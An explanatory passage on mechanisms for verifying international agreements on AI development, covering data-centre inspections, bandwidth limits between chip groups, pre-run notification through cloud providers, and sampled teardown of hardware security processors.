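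Some checks could start sooner. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that physical access can often replace missing technology. Inspectors could immediately begin visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras to check that the chips stay there. This would not show what the chips were computing, so Scher and Thiergart favour limiting the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128, for example, could have fast internal links but an external link too slow to exchange training updates, though fast enough to answer users' questions. They think this would need only minor changes to existing technology. Distributed training could weaken the method, since its developers are working to train models over slow links.

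The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes another early step, in which a developer notifies its government or an international body before a large run, and the cloud provider checks the notification before supplying computing power. A rival would gain more if the notification went to the international body, because the host government could not quietly withhold the notification. The cloud provider, however, would still be subject to that government's orders.

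Experts disagree widely about whether checks can be built into hardware, with estimates reported by the board ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility. Even if the design were sound, a government could tamper with devices during manufacturing. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that rivals jointly design a secure processor to accompany each AI chip, supervise its production and take apart one in every thousand finished devices. If a government had tampered with 1,000 devices, this sampling would have a 63% chance of including at least one of them. If it had tampered with only 100, the chance would be less than 10%. A large secret training run would need many tampered devices, but Aarne and Petrie note that stealing a finished model might require only one.
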